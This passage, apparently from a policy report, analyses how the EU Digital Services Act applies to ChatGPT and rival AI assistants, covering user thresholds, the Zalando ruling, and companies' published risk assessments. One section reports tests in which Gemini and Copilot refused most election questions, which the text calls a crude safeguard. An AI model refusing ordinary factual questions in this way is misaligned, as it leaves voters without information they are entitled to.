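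ChatGPT moved into the strictest tier in August, but its classification as a search engine was older. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, had treated it as one under the DSA's general duties since 2024.

### Counting the users

OpenAI's reported user numbers in the EU have grown very quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of 31 October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. The next half-yearly figure was 120.4 million. The Commission relied on a later figure, 159.1 million, when it designated the service. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

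All of these figures leave out people who use ChatGPT without its search feature. When OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure, it said the number did not describe "ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). This follows from Article 3(q) of the DSA, under which a search user must have seen information "indexed and presented" on the engine's interface. Someone who only asks ChatGPT to correct a letter sees nothing from an index. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user because the software decides for itself when to search. That means any user might become a search user, but the law counts only those who did.

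Under the DSA's preamble, everyone who engages with a service at least once in the period counts as a user, so a single search makes someone a user for that month. The number of users therefore depends on how often people use the assistant and how often it searches. If each prompt independently triggers a search with probability *p* and a person sends *n* prompts a month, the chance that at least one triggers a search is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

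If each prompt has a 0.1 probability of making its sender count toward the threshold, someone who sends 20 prompts has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of counting, and someone who sends five has about a 41% chance. For an assistant with 60 million monthly users in the EU, about 53 million would count if everyone sent 20 prompts, which is over the threshold, and about 25 million would count if everyone sent five, which is well under it. The assistant would cross the threshold at 14 prompts per person.

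| Prompts per person per month | Chance that a prompt triggers a search | Share of users who count | Users who count, out of 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 88% | 53 million |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 25 million |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 38 million |
| 5 | 46% | 95% | 57 million |
| 20 | 0% for half of users, 20% for the rest | 49% | 30 million |

The calculation assumes that whether one prompt triggers a search has no bearing on whether the next one does. Except in the last row, it also assumes that everyone's prompts are equally likely to trigger a search. Neither assumption is realistic. A voter who asks about fuel tax will probably ask several more questions that need current information, while a programmer may go months without triggering a search. Searches are then concentrated among fewer people, and since each person counts only once, the total falls. The last row has the same average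 search rate as the first, but it gives the assistant 30 million users instead of 53 million.

The third row points to a weakness in the rule. A company could cut its total from 53 million to 38 million, without losing any users, by making its assistant search half as often. The assistant would then answer more questions from memory, giving voters fewer sources to check, and would be more likely to describe outdated policies. This no longer matters for ChatGPT, whose search users number four times the threshold, but it could matter for a smaller assistant near the threshold.

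The fourth row uses the 46% search rate that Lorente and Gardhouse cite for ChatGPT. At that rate, nearly every regular user of the assistant counts as a search user, so the dispute over whether to count all users or only search users matters much less in practice.

### The Zalando case

The EU's courts have already dealt with a company that was only partly a platform. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on the same website through its Partner Programme. The Commission designated it a very large platform in April 2023, based on a count of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando challenged the designation in the General Court, arguing that only the Partner Programme should count and that the programme had about 30 million users, which Zalando estimated from the value of the programme's sales.

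The court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains that the judges agreed Zalando was a platform only for the other sellers' goods. Zalando itself supplied the information about its own stock, so that part of the business was not a hosting service. But Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen information from the other sellers, so the Commission could treat them all as having seen it. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, the website showed a single page for it, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or other details. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court held that anyone who sees the information counts as a user, whether or not they buy anything.

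OpenAI's software, by contrast, can record each search, and the company publishes a separate count of search users. That count was far over the threshold, so the Commission did not need to presume anything. The ruling would matter more for a company that mixed search so thoroughly into its assistant that it could not tell which users had searched. The Commission could then argue for counting all 60 million users in the example above, even if only 25 million had triggered a search, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.

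The judgment also bears on whether a service that rewrites other people's material can be an intermediary. Zalando argued that it could not be one because it edited the sellers' descriptions and pictures. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* reports that the court rejected this argument because the information still came at least partly from the sellers. That helps the Commission where ChatGPT summarises pages it has found, but the comparison is imperfect. The sellers gave Zalando their descriptions to publish, whereas a newspaper whose article ChatGPT summarises may have no dealings with OpenAI. Answers ChatGPT generates without looking up pages are closer to Zalando's descriptions of its own stock, which the court left outside the definition of a platform.

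Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists its grounds, including claims that the judges wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof. If the Court accepts these claims, the Commission would have to show how many people used the regulated part of a mixed service, and would depend heavily on the company's own data to do so.

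### Whether the designation covers ordinary chat

In December 2025, before the Commission decided on ChatGPT's designation, a cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament asked whether ChatGPT's search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*).

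The August decision left the question open. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that a request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The fuel-tax voter could easily ask both kinds of question in one conversation. The voter asks which parties want the cut, and ChatGPT searches and replies with links. The voter then asks, "So which one would be best for me?" The model may answer from the pages it has already found, without another search. If the designation covers only search, the Commission could examine the first answer but perhaps not the second, which may well have more effect on the vote.

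The Commission's earlier decisions show that it can designate one part of an app. PPC Land notes that the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because Channels, a feature for public broadcasts, had 51.7 million users. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They think the ChatGPT decision does not separate the product's functions and that this is consistent with earlier designations, but Snapchat is at least as good an example of leaving private conversation out. The evidence on ChatGPT itself is mixed, because the Commission's press release names ChatGPT as a whole, while the user figure behind the decision covers only its search feature.

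Ordinary chat could still come under the duties if the European Commission accepts Vermeulen and Lemoine's suggestion to treat it as a "related system", a phrase from Article 34(1). The Commission has announced that it can now investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system". The suggestion is awkward because conversation is the main part of ChatGPT, yet it would be treated as secondary to a smaller function.

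The argument is much stronger for the language model than for all uses of ChatGPT. The same model writes the answers with and without a search, so a tendency to leave out small parties could affect both. OpenAI would have to test the model to properly assess the search feature's risk to elections. The argument is harder to apply to emotional dependence, which can grow over months of conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that such risks from the chatbot itself fall outside the law's strongest duties. Bassini is more optimistic in Il Sole 24 Ore and expects that the Commission will be able to require protections for users' mental well-being in the application itself, perhaps including emergency mechanisms for people in immediate danger.

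The Next Web expects the first formal request for information to OpenAI to show how broadly the Commission interprets its decision. A request limited to search queries and citations would suggest a narrow interpretation, while questions about long conversations or the model's memory of its users would suggest that the Commission sees the whole assistant as its responsibility.

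## Similar assistants under different duties

However broadly the Commission reads its decision on ChatGPT, it leaves out Google's Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude and the AI search service Perplexity. The voter can ask any of them which parties want to cut fuel tax and get the same kind of written answer. But of these four companies, only OpenAI will soon have to assess what its standalone assistant's answers do to an election. Supporters of a joint regime can argue that this invites regulatory arbitrage. Their argument needs three premises:

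1. The products do similar work.
2. Their duties depend on how the company packages them.
3. Firms, users or harms move to the products with lighter duties.

If only the first two are true, the law treats similar companies unequally. That may be reason enough to change it, but it is arbitrage only if some activity shifts in response to the unequal treatment.

### Similar work

The companies advertise their assistants in similar terms. According to Çetin and colleagues, Microsoft promotes Copilot's "AI-powered search", Google tells users that Gemini "is grounded in Google Search", and xAI says that Grok draws on X posts and web pages. Their paper also cites a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which the two largest categories were practical guidance and seeking information.

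Two Google products make a closer comparison. AI Mode, a feature of Google Search, opens a separate page that looks like a chatbot. The Gemini app is a chatbot at its own web address. Both use Google's Gemini technology, and a voter could ask either one the fuel-tax question in much the same way.

The likeness is weaker when people ask assistants to write code, correct letters or talk through a personal problem, because Bing's results page was never a substitute for that kind of help. The premise therefore holds well for questions about the world, which matter most for elections, but much less well for other uses.

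### Where each assistant stands

How an assistant is packaged makes little difference to its basic duties under the DSA. Anthropic, for example, publishes a transparency report because "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service fall under the law. Duties differ in the strictest tier. The table shows the position in late 2026, using the European Commission's list of 6 November and the companies' own figures.

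| Assistant | Packaging | In the strictest tier? | Published monthly EU users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Bing | Inside a search engine | Yes, through Bing | Bing: 119 million |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Inside a search engine | Yes, through Google Search | Google Search: 364 million |
| Gemini app | Beside a search engine | No | No figure on the Commission's list |
| Grok in X | Inside a social platform | Yes, through X | X: 115.1 million |
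| Meta AI | Inside social and messaging apps | Probably in Facebook and Instagram, unclear in WhatsApp | Facebook and Instagram: 259 million each; WhatsApp: 51.7 million |
| ChatGPT before 31 August 2026 | Stands alone | No | Search feature: 159.1 million |
| ChatGPT since 31 August 2026 | Stands alone | Yes, with extra duties from January 2027 | Search feature: 185.6 million |
| Claude | Stands alone | No | "Well below" 45 million |
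| Perplexity | Stands alone | No | No figure on the Commission's list |

The figures for the embedded assistants cover the whole host service, so Bing's 119 million includes people who never open Copilot. Anthropic's statement includes no number and covers the six months to October 2025.

The Commission has designated the host services, and the duties cover their assistants as parts of those services. It has acted on that basis twice. In May 2024 it asked Microsoft about the risks of Copilot in Bing, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok under X's designation. Google prepared a separate risk assessment for AI Overviews. The entries for AI Mode and Meta AI are inferred only from the host's status.

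One assistant can have several legal statuses at once. Meta AI appears in Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission designated as whole services, and in WhatsApp, which qualified because of its public Channels feature. A voter who asks Meta AI about fuel tax in a private WhatsApp chat may therefore have less protection than one who asks it in Instagram. People can likewise use Grok inside X or separately. Bassini and Palumbo point out on Verfassungsblog that the Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok.

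How an assistant is packaged also affects how soon the duties begin. Microsoft launched Copilot, then called Bing Chat, in February 2023, and the Commission designated Bing that April. The DSA's strictest duties applied to the assistant about six months after its launch. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, and the same duties will apply to it 27 months after launch. Part of the difference is fair, because Bing already had a large audience and ChatGPT's search feature had to build one. But Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so for more than two years the strictest duties covered those models' answers in Microsoft's search engine but not in OpenAI's own product.

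The second premise is therefore sound, although the Commission has never said that a separate assistant is exempt. A spokesman told Reuters in April 2026 that large language models could fall under the DSA and that the Commission had to analyse them "case-by-case". The Gemini app may be absent from the list because the Commission has not decided its case.

### Why Gemini stands apart from Google Search

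In a report for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin and colleagues make the most specific claim that a company has used how it packages its products to limit its duties. They write that Google's earlier separation of Gemini from Search "can be seen as a regulatory strategy", because generated answers on the main search page come under Search's designation. They note that Google first listed Gemini as part of its services and later moved it to a category called "Gemini Apps", with its own policy guidelines. The same separation appears in Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini app.

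This shows that the separation limits Google's duties, but not that Google separated the products for that reason. Çetin and colleagues infer that motive from the result and cite no internal document or statement by Google.

Google's other decisions suggest more ordinary reasons for keeping Gemini separate from Search. It runs Gemini as a separate product worldwide, including in countries where the DSA does not apply. ChatGPT had already shown that people would visit a chatbot's own website, and a product that also drafts letters and reads uploaded files does not obviously belong on a search page. Google also put generated answers into Search itself, introducing AI Overviews in May 2024 and bringing them to Europe in March 2025, almost two years after the Commission had designated Google Search. It would not have done this if it were determined to keep its AI answers out of the DSA's strictest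 tier.

Google may have waited ten months before the European launch because it was worried about the DSA, or because it needed time for more languages and for other EU laws. It was less cautious on Android phones. MacRumors (2026) reports that Google launched Gemini's Android features in Europe before dealing with the Digital Markets Act, whereas Apple decided to leave its new Siri AI out of the EU when iOS 27 launches. An internal document, or a product that Google had split only in Europe, would settle what Google intended. Without either, we can conclude only that Google benefits from an arrangement it may well have chosen for other reasons.

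The benefit may not last. Çetin and colleagues first published their report in December 2025, when a standalone assistant seemed to fit the AI Act better than the DSA. Since ChatGPT's designation, an assistant that searches the web and has enough users can fall into the strictest tier even if it has a separate website.

The Gemini app probably has enough EU search users to reach the 45 million threshold. It had more than 750 million monthly users worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google says Gemini tops 750 million monthly users*, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than a billion in October 2026. Gemini would have reached the threshold if 6% of the 750 million were in the EU and had used the app to search. The 120.4 million EU search users that OpenAI reported in October 2025 were about 15% of an outside estimate of ChatGPT's worldwide users,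 810 million. That estimate is probably too low, which makes the share too high, but even half of 15% would give Gemini about 56 million. This comparison is rough, since Europeans may use the two products differently.

### Whether anything moves

Most large companies have put their assistants in services designated under the DSA, which they would tend to avoid if they were trying to escape the law. Microsoft kept Copilot in Bing after Bing's designation, Meta put its assistant into apps with hundreds of millions of European users, and X offers Grok beside its feed. Access to an existing audience seems to have mattered more to them than the extra duties. Apple did change its plans for Siri because of EU rules, but it withheld the product instead of repackaging it, and a different law was involved.

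Users have moved more clearly to ChatGPT's search feature, though presumably very few of them knew or cared which duties OpenAI had. All of the feature's growth so far took place before the extra duties applied. Whatever the users' reasons, more questions about parties and policies now receive answers that no DSA risk assessment covers.

It is less certain that these users left search engines. Çetin and colleagues found too little public data to say that AI search had replaced ordinary search. At least one small search engine, DuckDuckGo, gained EU users while assistants spread. In the company's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, the search engine's estimated monthly users rise from 13.8 million in February 2023 to 22.2 million in June 2026, while its assistant, Duck.ai, is counted separately and has only 0.6 million.

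The claim that harms move to services with lighter duties has the least evidence behind it. AI Forensics tested three assistants during the 2024 European Parliament elections, when Copilot in Bing was in the strictest tier and Gemini and ChatGPT were not. Gemini refused to answer election questions about 98% of the time, Copilot about half the time and ChatGPT almost never. If lighter duties led to weaker safeguards, Copilot should have refused most often. Copilot refused 90% of English prompts but only 28% of German ones, and three months later its English rate had fallen to about 30%, without any public explanation.

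Refusing is a crude safeguard, since a voter who gets no answer about fuel tax is no better informed. The test also came less than a year after Bing's duties began. Still, the assistants' behaviour did not match their legal status. Çetin and colleagues say that, after public criticism, Microsoft and Google added a layer that blocked election questions, which suggests that bad publicity changed the products more than the DSA did in that period.

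### Thresholds, small services and growth

Defenders of the present rules reply that any threshold leaves some services just outside it. Roblox entered the strictest tier with 46.6 million users, and the adult site XNXX is on the list at exactly 45 million. A service does not become dangerous on reaching 45 million users, but size is still relevant because a mistake in a larger service reaches more people. The line between AI Mode and the Gemini app has nothing to do with size, so this defense does not apply to it.

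The same defenders can add that small services pose smaller risks, which is a good reason to leave Claude out. If an assistant with five million EU users gets a party's fuel-tax policy wrong, it misleads far fewer people than ChatGPT would. But the threshold applies to the whole EU, while most elections are national, and 23 of the 27 member states have fewer than 45 million inhabitants. Every adult in Latvia could rely on the same assistant, and it would still be far below the strictest tier. Small services can also share a model. Perplexity has offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, so one model's errors could reach many people through several services that are each too small for designation. The AI Act's duties for model makers are better suited to that problem than the DSA's.

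A third reply is that the Commission can designate a service once it has grown. It did so with ChatGPT, but slowly. The search feature's average number of users was just below the threshold in the six months to March 2025 and was rising quickly, so the later months were probably already above it. The extra duties start almost two years after that.

Much of the delay came from doubt about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The next case should go faster now that the Commission has decided one. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises services with search or recommendation features and a large EU audience to treat designation as a matter of "when", not "if". It quotes the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold".

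Designating a service once it has grown also depends on someone counting its users. The European Commission explains that platforms and search engines must update their user figures at least every six months. A company that regards its assistant as neither has no obvious reason to publish a figure. The Commission can determine user numbers itself, as its list shows it did for two adult sites, Pornhub and Stripchat. For the Gemini app, it would first have to conclude that the app is a search engine, and would then need Google's data to show how many people use it as one.

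### When the designated firm has the complaint

Unequal duties also give designated companies a reason to object. By October 2025, ChatGPT's search feature had about as many EU users as Bing. Microsoft had all the extra duties and OpenAI had none, although they were competing to answer the same questions.

From January 2027, OpenAI will be able to make a similar complaint about Google. It will have to assess major new ChatGPT features before launch, while Google has to do this for AI Mode but not for the same feature in the Gemini app. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the duty to burden AI companies more than traditional services, because their models and features change quickly and there is little guidance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *ChatGPT’s EU digital rulebook designation could slow innovation cycle, create precedent*, asked how much the DSA might delay new models in ChatGPT, at least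 in Europe, and how far the AI Act could restore a level playing field. The AI Act can do part of this, since its rules for the most capable models apply to Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but it has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly public audit of a service. Until the duties start, it is impossible to judge whether the DSA will slow OpenAI down.

Companies contest their regulatory status, which suggests they find it burdensome. MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026) reports that Google went to court after the EU refused to recategorise Google Shopping, one of several cases about how to count users. None of these cases shows a company moving a function to a category with lighter duties, but they show a motive for doing so.

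The EU sometimes makes duties unequal on purpose. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google under the Digital Markets Act to give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and gave it a year to comply. The heavier duty is meant to offset the advantage that controlling Android gives Google over other assistants. The European Commission (2026) said it hoped alternatives to Google Search and Gemini would emerge.

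The search-engine label can qualify a chatbot for Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act, Search Engine Journal reported. A small AI company might therefore want the label under that law while staying below the DSA's threshold. For OpenAI, the label could become more burdensome. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a "gatekeeper" designation under the Digital Markets Act, which would bring obligations like Google's, "no longer looks far-fetched".

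### A rule based on function

A function-based rule would assign duties according to what a service does for its users, regardless of where the company puts it. Slaughter and May and Burges Salmon both read the August designations as a step in this direction. But the proposal covers several different rules, which burden different companies.

| Rule | Whom it would probably add | What it would leave unsolved |
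|---|---|---|
| Treat every assistant that searches the web as a search engine, and keep the 45 million threshold | The Gemini app, and the separate versions of Grok and Meta AI if they are large enough | A company could divide its users among several products |
| Count users of the function across all of a company's products | Companies whose assistants are each below the threshold | Many people use more than one of the products |
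| Include answers that involve no search | Ordinary chat in all large assistants, and perhaps assistants in phones and office software | Lawmakers would have to define which conversations count |
| Drop the threshold | Claude, Perplexity, Duck.ai and many smaller services | The cost per user would be highest for the smallest companies |

The Commission could adopt the first rule without new legislation by reading "search engine" functionally, as Schaal and colleagues proposed on Verfassungsblog. The rule would treat AI Mode and the Gemini app alike to the extent that Gemini searches the web, and it would not affect small services. It is the easiest way to remove the inconsistency that Çetin and colleagues identified.

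Adding up users across products could count the same person twice. If a company has 30 million users of an assistant in its search engine and 30 million users of a separate app, its total could be anywhere from 30 million, if they are all the same people, to 60 million, if nobody uses both. It reaches the 45 million threshold only if no more than 15 million people use both, and only the company's account data can show how many do. After the Zalando judgment, the Commission might presume the higher number when a company cannot separate its users, but that part of the judgment is under appeal.

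Covering answers from memory would close the gap that troubled Schaldemose, and companies could no longer reduce their user numbers by making an assistant search less. But it would make it harder to decide what the rules should cover. Someone using Copilot in Microsoft's office software might ask it to shorten a report and then ask which party would cut fuel tax. A rule for services that answer "questions on any subject" would cover the whole product because of the second request. A rule for political or health questions would require Microsoft to sort users' conversations by subject, which raises privacy concerns.

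Dropping the threshold would do the most harm for the least benefit. DuckDuckGo estimates that Duck.ai has 0.6 million users, with a margin of error as large as the estimate itself. If a full audit cost the same for Duck.ai as for ChatGPT's search feature, it would cost about 300 times as much per user, and an audit at a tenth of the price would still cost about 30 times as much.

Lighter duties could more reasonably apply to small assistants. Çetin and colleagues suggested extending the DSA's system for reporting illegal content to ChatGPT before any designation, including its "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose reports receive priority. Bassini and Palumbo would go further by extending their offer of lenient liability rules to small and medium-sized AI companies. These rules would protect the companies from liability for text their own models wrote.

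## What the first risk assessments of feeds and search engines showed

Extending the strictest tier to more assistants would help voters only if its duties change what companies do. Companies that run feeds and search engines have assessed the systemic risks of those services every year since 2023, and their published reports are the best available evidence of whether the duties have that effect.

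### The yearly cycle

Under Article 34, a provider lists how its service could contribute to systemic risks, then judges how severe and how probable each risk is. The DSA's preamble suggests judging severity by how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to undo. TikTok and Google rate each risk twice, once without safeguards (inherent risk) and once with them (residual risk).

Under Article 35, the provider has to reduce the risks without unnecessarily harming fundamental rights. A filter that hid every post about fuel tax would stop false claims about it but also silence political parties on the subject. The European Board for Digital Services, where the Commission and the national coordinators work together, adds that providers should test their assumptions with the groups most at risk.

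An outside auditor then checks the provider's work. Article 42 requires the provider to send its reports to the Commission and its national coordinator, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit. The provider may leave out confidential information when it publishes. It repeats this process every year and does an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact.

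Companies publish their risk assessments only after an audit, so the public sees the first one late. The first very large services had to comply from August 2023, but their reports did not appear until late November 2024, about 15 months later. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, point out that some of these reports were already the companies' second. The next round followed in late 2025. Google published its report that December, earlier than the law required, but the report covered a period that had ended in June. If OpenAI takes as long as the first group did, voters will not see its first report until about April 2028.

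The DSA lets each provider choose how to score risks, and that choice can change which risks rank highest. Suppose a provider scores severity and probability from 1 to 5. Giving voters the wrong election date might score 5 for severity and 1 for probability, while leaving out a small party might score 2 and 4. If the provider multiplies the scores, the omission ranks higher (8 against 5). If it doubles severity and adds probability, the wrong date ranks higher (11 against 8). Google weights severity more heavily, so rare but severe risks rank above frequent but mild ones. It gives no figures for the weights.

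### TikTok and repeated videos

In its 2025 report, TikTok examined the risk of its feed showing someone many similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content". A teenager who watches a few videos about dieting may soon see dozens, even if none breaks the platform's rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, traces how TikTok handled this risk.

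TikTok accepted that personalised recommendations can narrow what people see and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being. But it did not rate this risk separately from overuse of the app, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges, which it grouped with it in a category called "Online Engagement Risks". TikTok rated the severity of the whole category Medium-High and its probability Likely. These ratings gave an inherent risk of Medium-High, which its safeguards reduced to Medium.

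These ratings cover minors and adults together, although TikTok describes the risks to each group separately. They also combine harms that can rise or fall independently. If TikTok got better at removing dangerous challenges, the rating could fall even if teenagers saw just as many dieting videos.

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok does not state how much repetition it allows. To support the Medium rating, it cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up. TikTok also reports how many people use its well-being tools, which does not show whether the tools help them.

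A more useful test would compare how many similar videos people see in a row with dispersion on and with it off. TikTok controls both the software and the viewing data, so it could run this test much more easily than an outside researcher.

### Google Search and its 39 risks

In its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments* (2025), Google divided the possible harms from Search into 39 short "risk statements" and rated each one. It published the results mainly in words, discussing the risks it found "elevated" and describing others as low, so readers cannot compare all 39 ratings.

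Google found a low overall residual risk to media pluralism and to people's ability to make informed choices. It says its software recognises election questions and gives extra weight to reliable sources when answering them. Outside raters help it test ranking changes, and a page's political viewpoint does not affect its position.

Google cites outside research to support this assessment. A Stanford team collected four million web addresses from the first page of results for every candidate in the 2018 US federal elections and found that Search did not exclude sources from the left or the right. The Economist found no ideological bias in Google's news results in 2019. In 2022, researchers in Hamburg ran 3,537 queries from Germany and the United States and found that Google's top results included more distinct websites than those of three competitors. The studies are good evidence about ordinary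 search results, but none examined an EU election, and all predate Google's launch of AI Overviews in Europe.

The evidence is much better for sexual images shared without the subject's consent. Google rated the inherent risk as high and accepted that it could still improve. It made removal requests easier and lowered the ranking of websites from which it had removed many fake images. It reports that its changes over the year cut exposure to explicit image results by more than 70%. Google also tested the warnings it shows to people who search for child sexual abuse images, and found they reduced follow-up searches for such material by 15%. Unlike TikTok's removal figures, these figures measure the behaviour that the safeguards are supposed to change.

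Google deliberately accepts some of the remaining risk. It leaves harmful but legal pages available to people who clearly look for them, because it considers access to information the main purpose of a search engine. It applies stricter rules to features that highlight particular content, such as the short extracts it sometimes shows above the links, because people may find highlighted content more credible. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI answers.

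Microsoft rated Bing's residual risks to civic discourse and elections, public health and public security "Low" in both its second- and third-year assessments. Two companies therefore report low risks to public debate from their search engines, but each designed its own method, so we can't tell which search engine is safer for voters.

### Missing measurements

Reviews of larger numbers of reports found the same shortage of evidence. *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, covers 19 services from the first round. It criticises the companies for giving too little detail about the data, metrics and methods they used to judge risks and safeguards.

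The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) reached similar conclusions about later reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It could not tell how the companies had judged the severity and likelihood of risks, or how consulting outside groups had affected the results. It also found that the companies paid too little attention to Europe's different regions and languages. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, summarized the review in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, which notes that the reports often exceed 100 pages but lack the detail needed to understand the companies' decisions.

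Another review, What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation*, looked only at the payments and advertising income that platforms offer to people who post. Such payments could reward someone for posting false but popular claims about fuel tax. X scored highest for how well it assessed this risk, with 7 out of 20, and LinkedIn scored 1.

Several of these reviewers campaign for stricter regulation, and they use their own criteria. But anyone can check their main complaint by comparing TikTok's removal figures with the purpose of its dispersion software. The figures don't measure whether the software achieves that purpose.

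It is also hard to tell whether the duties have reduced harm. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the think tank CFG, describes a study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which used AI models to classify Facebook posts from Polish and Lithuanian accounts. The researchers compared 2023 with 2024 and found no overall fall in harmful content after the DSA took effect. The study covers one platform and two countries, and without a comparison group it can't show whether harmful content would otherwise have increased. But it doesn't support the idea that the first assessments had a large, quick effect.

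### Content before design

Companies wrote more about what users post than about how their own products spread it. Liberties and EPD compared how companies described threats to elections and public debate in the two published rounds of risk assessments. Their second review covered Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. EPD reports "no meaningful evolution" between the rounds and says the companies still presented the risks as coming mainly from outsiders.

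The companies are partly right to blame outsiders. Google names highly motivated bad actors as a main concern, and it did not create the scam websites or fake images in its index. But when a false video about fuel tax reaches millions of strangers on TikTok, it does so mostly through the recommender system. A company that describes only the person who posted the video leaves out the recommender system, which it controls.

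Internal documents suggest that some companies knew more about their designs than they published. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with evidence from American lawsuits over harm to minors. It found that both companies had studied how recommendations, notifications and similar features prolong use, but gave comparatively little evidence about this in their assessments. Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. Lawsuits bring out selected documents, so these may not represent all of the companies' research. Still, a regulator would need a figure like this to judge whether the feature was an effective safeguard.

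In their review of the first round, Liberties and EPD found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical, although people use the two apps differently. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, several American companies changed how they described hate speech, misinformation and diversity in their 2025 reports, reflecting political changes in the United States. This makes it harder to compare one year with the next, because a rating can change when a company redefines a risk, even if users see the same posts.

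### Late and incomplete publication

Outsiders can correct a weak assessment only if they can read it. When the first reports came out, *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) raised questions about their publication dates, redactions and formats. Redactions are sometimes justified, since a full account of how Google detects spam would help spammers avoid detection. But readers can't tell whether a redacted passage protects users or spares the company embarrassment.

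The Commission has also withheld assessments. It refused a request for one company's report without examining it, presuming that such documents should stay confidential. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found this to be maladministration and recommended that the Commission review the document individually and release as much as possible. The case matters for newly designated services because the Commission will have OpenAI's first assessment long before anyone else.

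### The Board's two reports

The European Board for Digital Services has to report every year on the most prominent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. It adopted its first report in November 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the main findings included risks to mental health and minors. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes the 48-page report as generally favourable about how platforms manage these risks.

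That view relied heavily on the companies' own accounts. An academic critique, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), argues that the Board should examine the companies' assessments critically and make more use of detailed research by academics and civil society.

The second report, from July 2026, covers assessments that 23 platforms and two search engines submitted between February 2025 and February 2026. It improves on the first by including risks that companies had not reported but several independent experts had identified, and by grouping safeguards by type of service, with a separate part for search engines. The Board also identified business models that reward time spent on a service as one reason companies make riskier design choices.

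However, the Board again named no best practices, and it said that nothing in the report was guidance or a judgement on any company's compliance. Companies can therefore use the report to learn what others do, but not whether those measures work. The Board expects better evidence in later years, partly from researchers who obtain data under Article 40.

### Cases about design

The Commission has taken a firmer position in its own investigations. Its first case about a feature launch concerned TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app. In April 2024, TikTok introduced a programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risks, including addiction among minors, before the launch. TikTok suspended the programme within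 days, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU and not to replace it with a similar one.

Later cases challenge features at the centre of the products.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objected to | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | TikTok Lite | Rewards for using the app, without a risk assessment before launch | Programme withdrawn under a binding commitment |
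| February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok's "For You" feed | Repeated recommendations of videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Preliminary finding |

In February, the Commission argued in a preliminary finding on TikTok that constant new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It also found TikTok's safeguards inadequate, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. The company can examine the evidence and reply before any decision.

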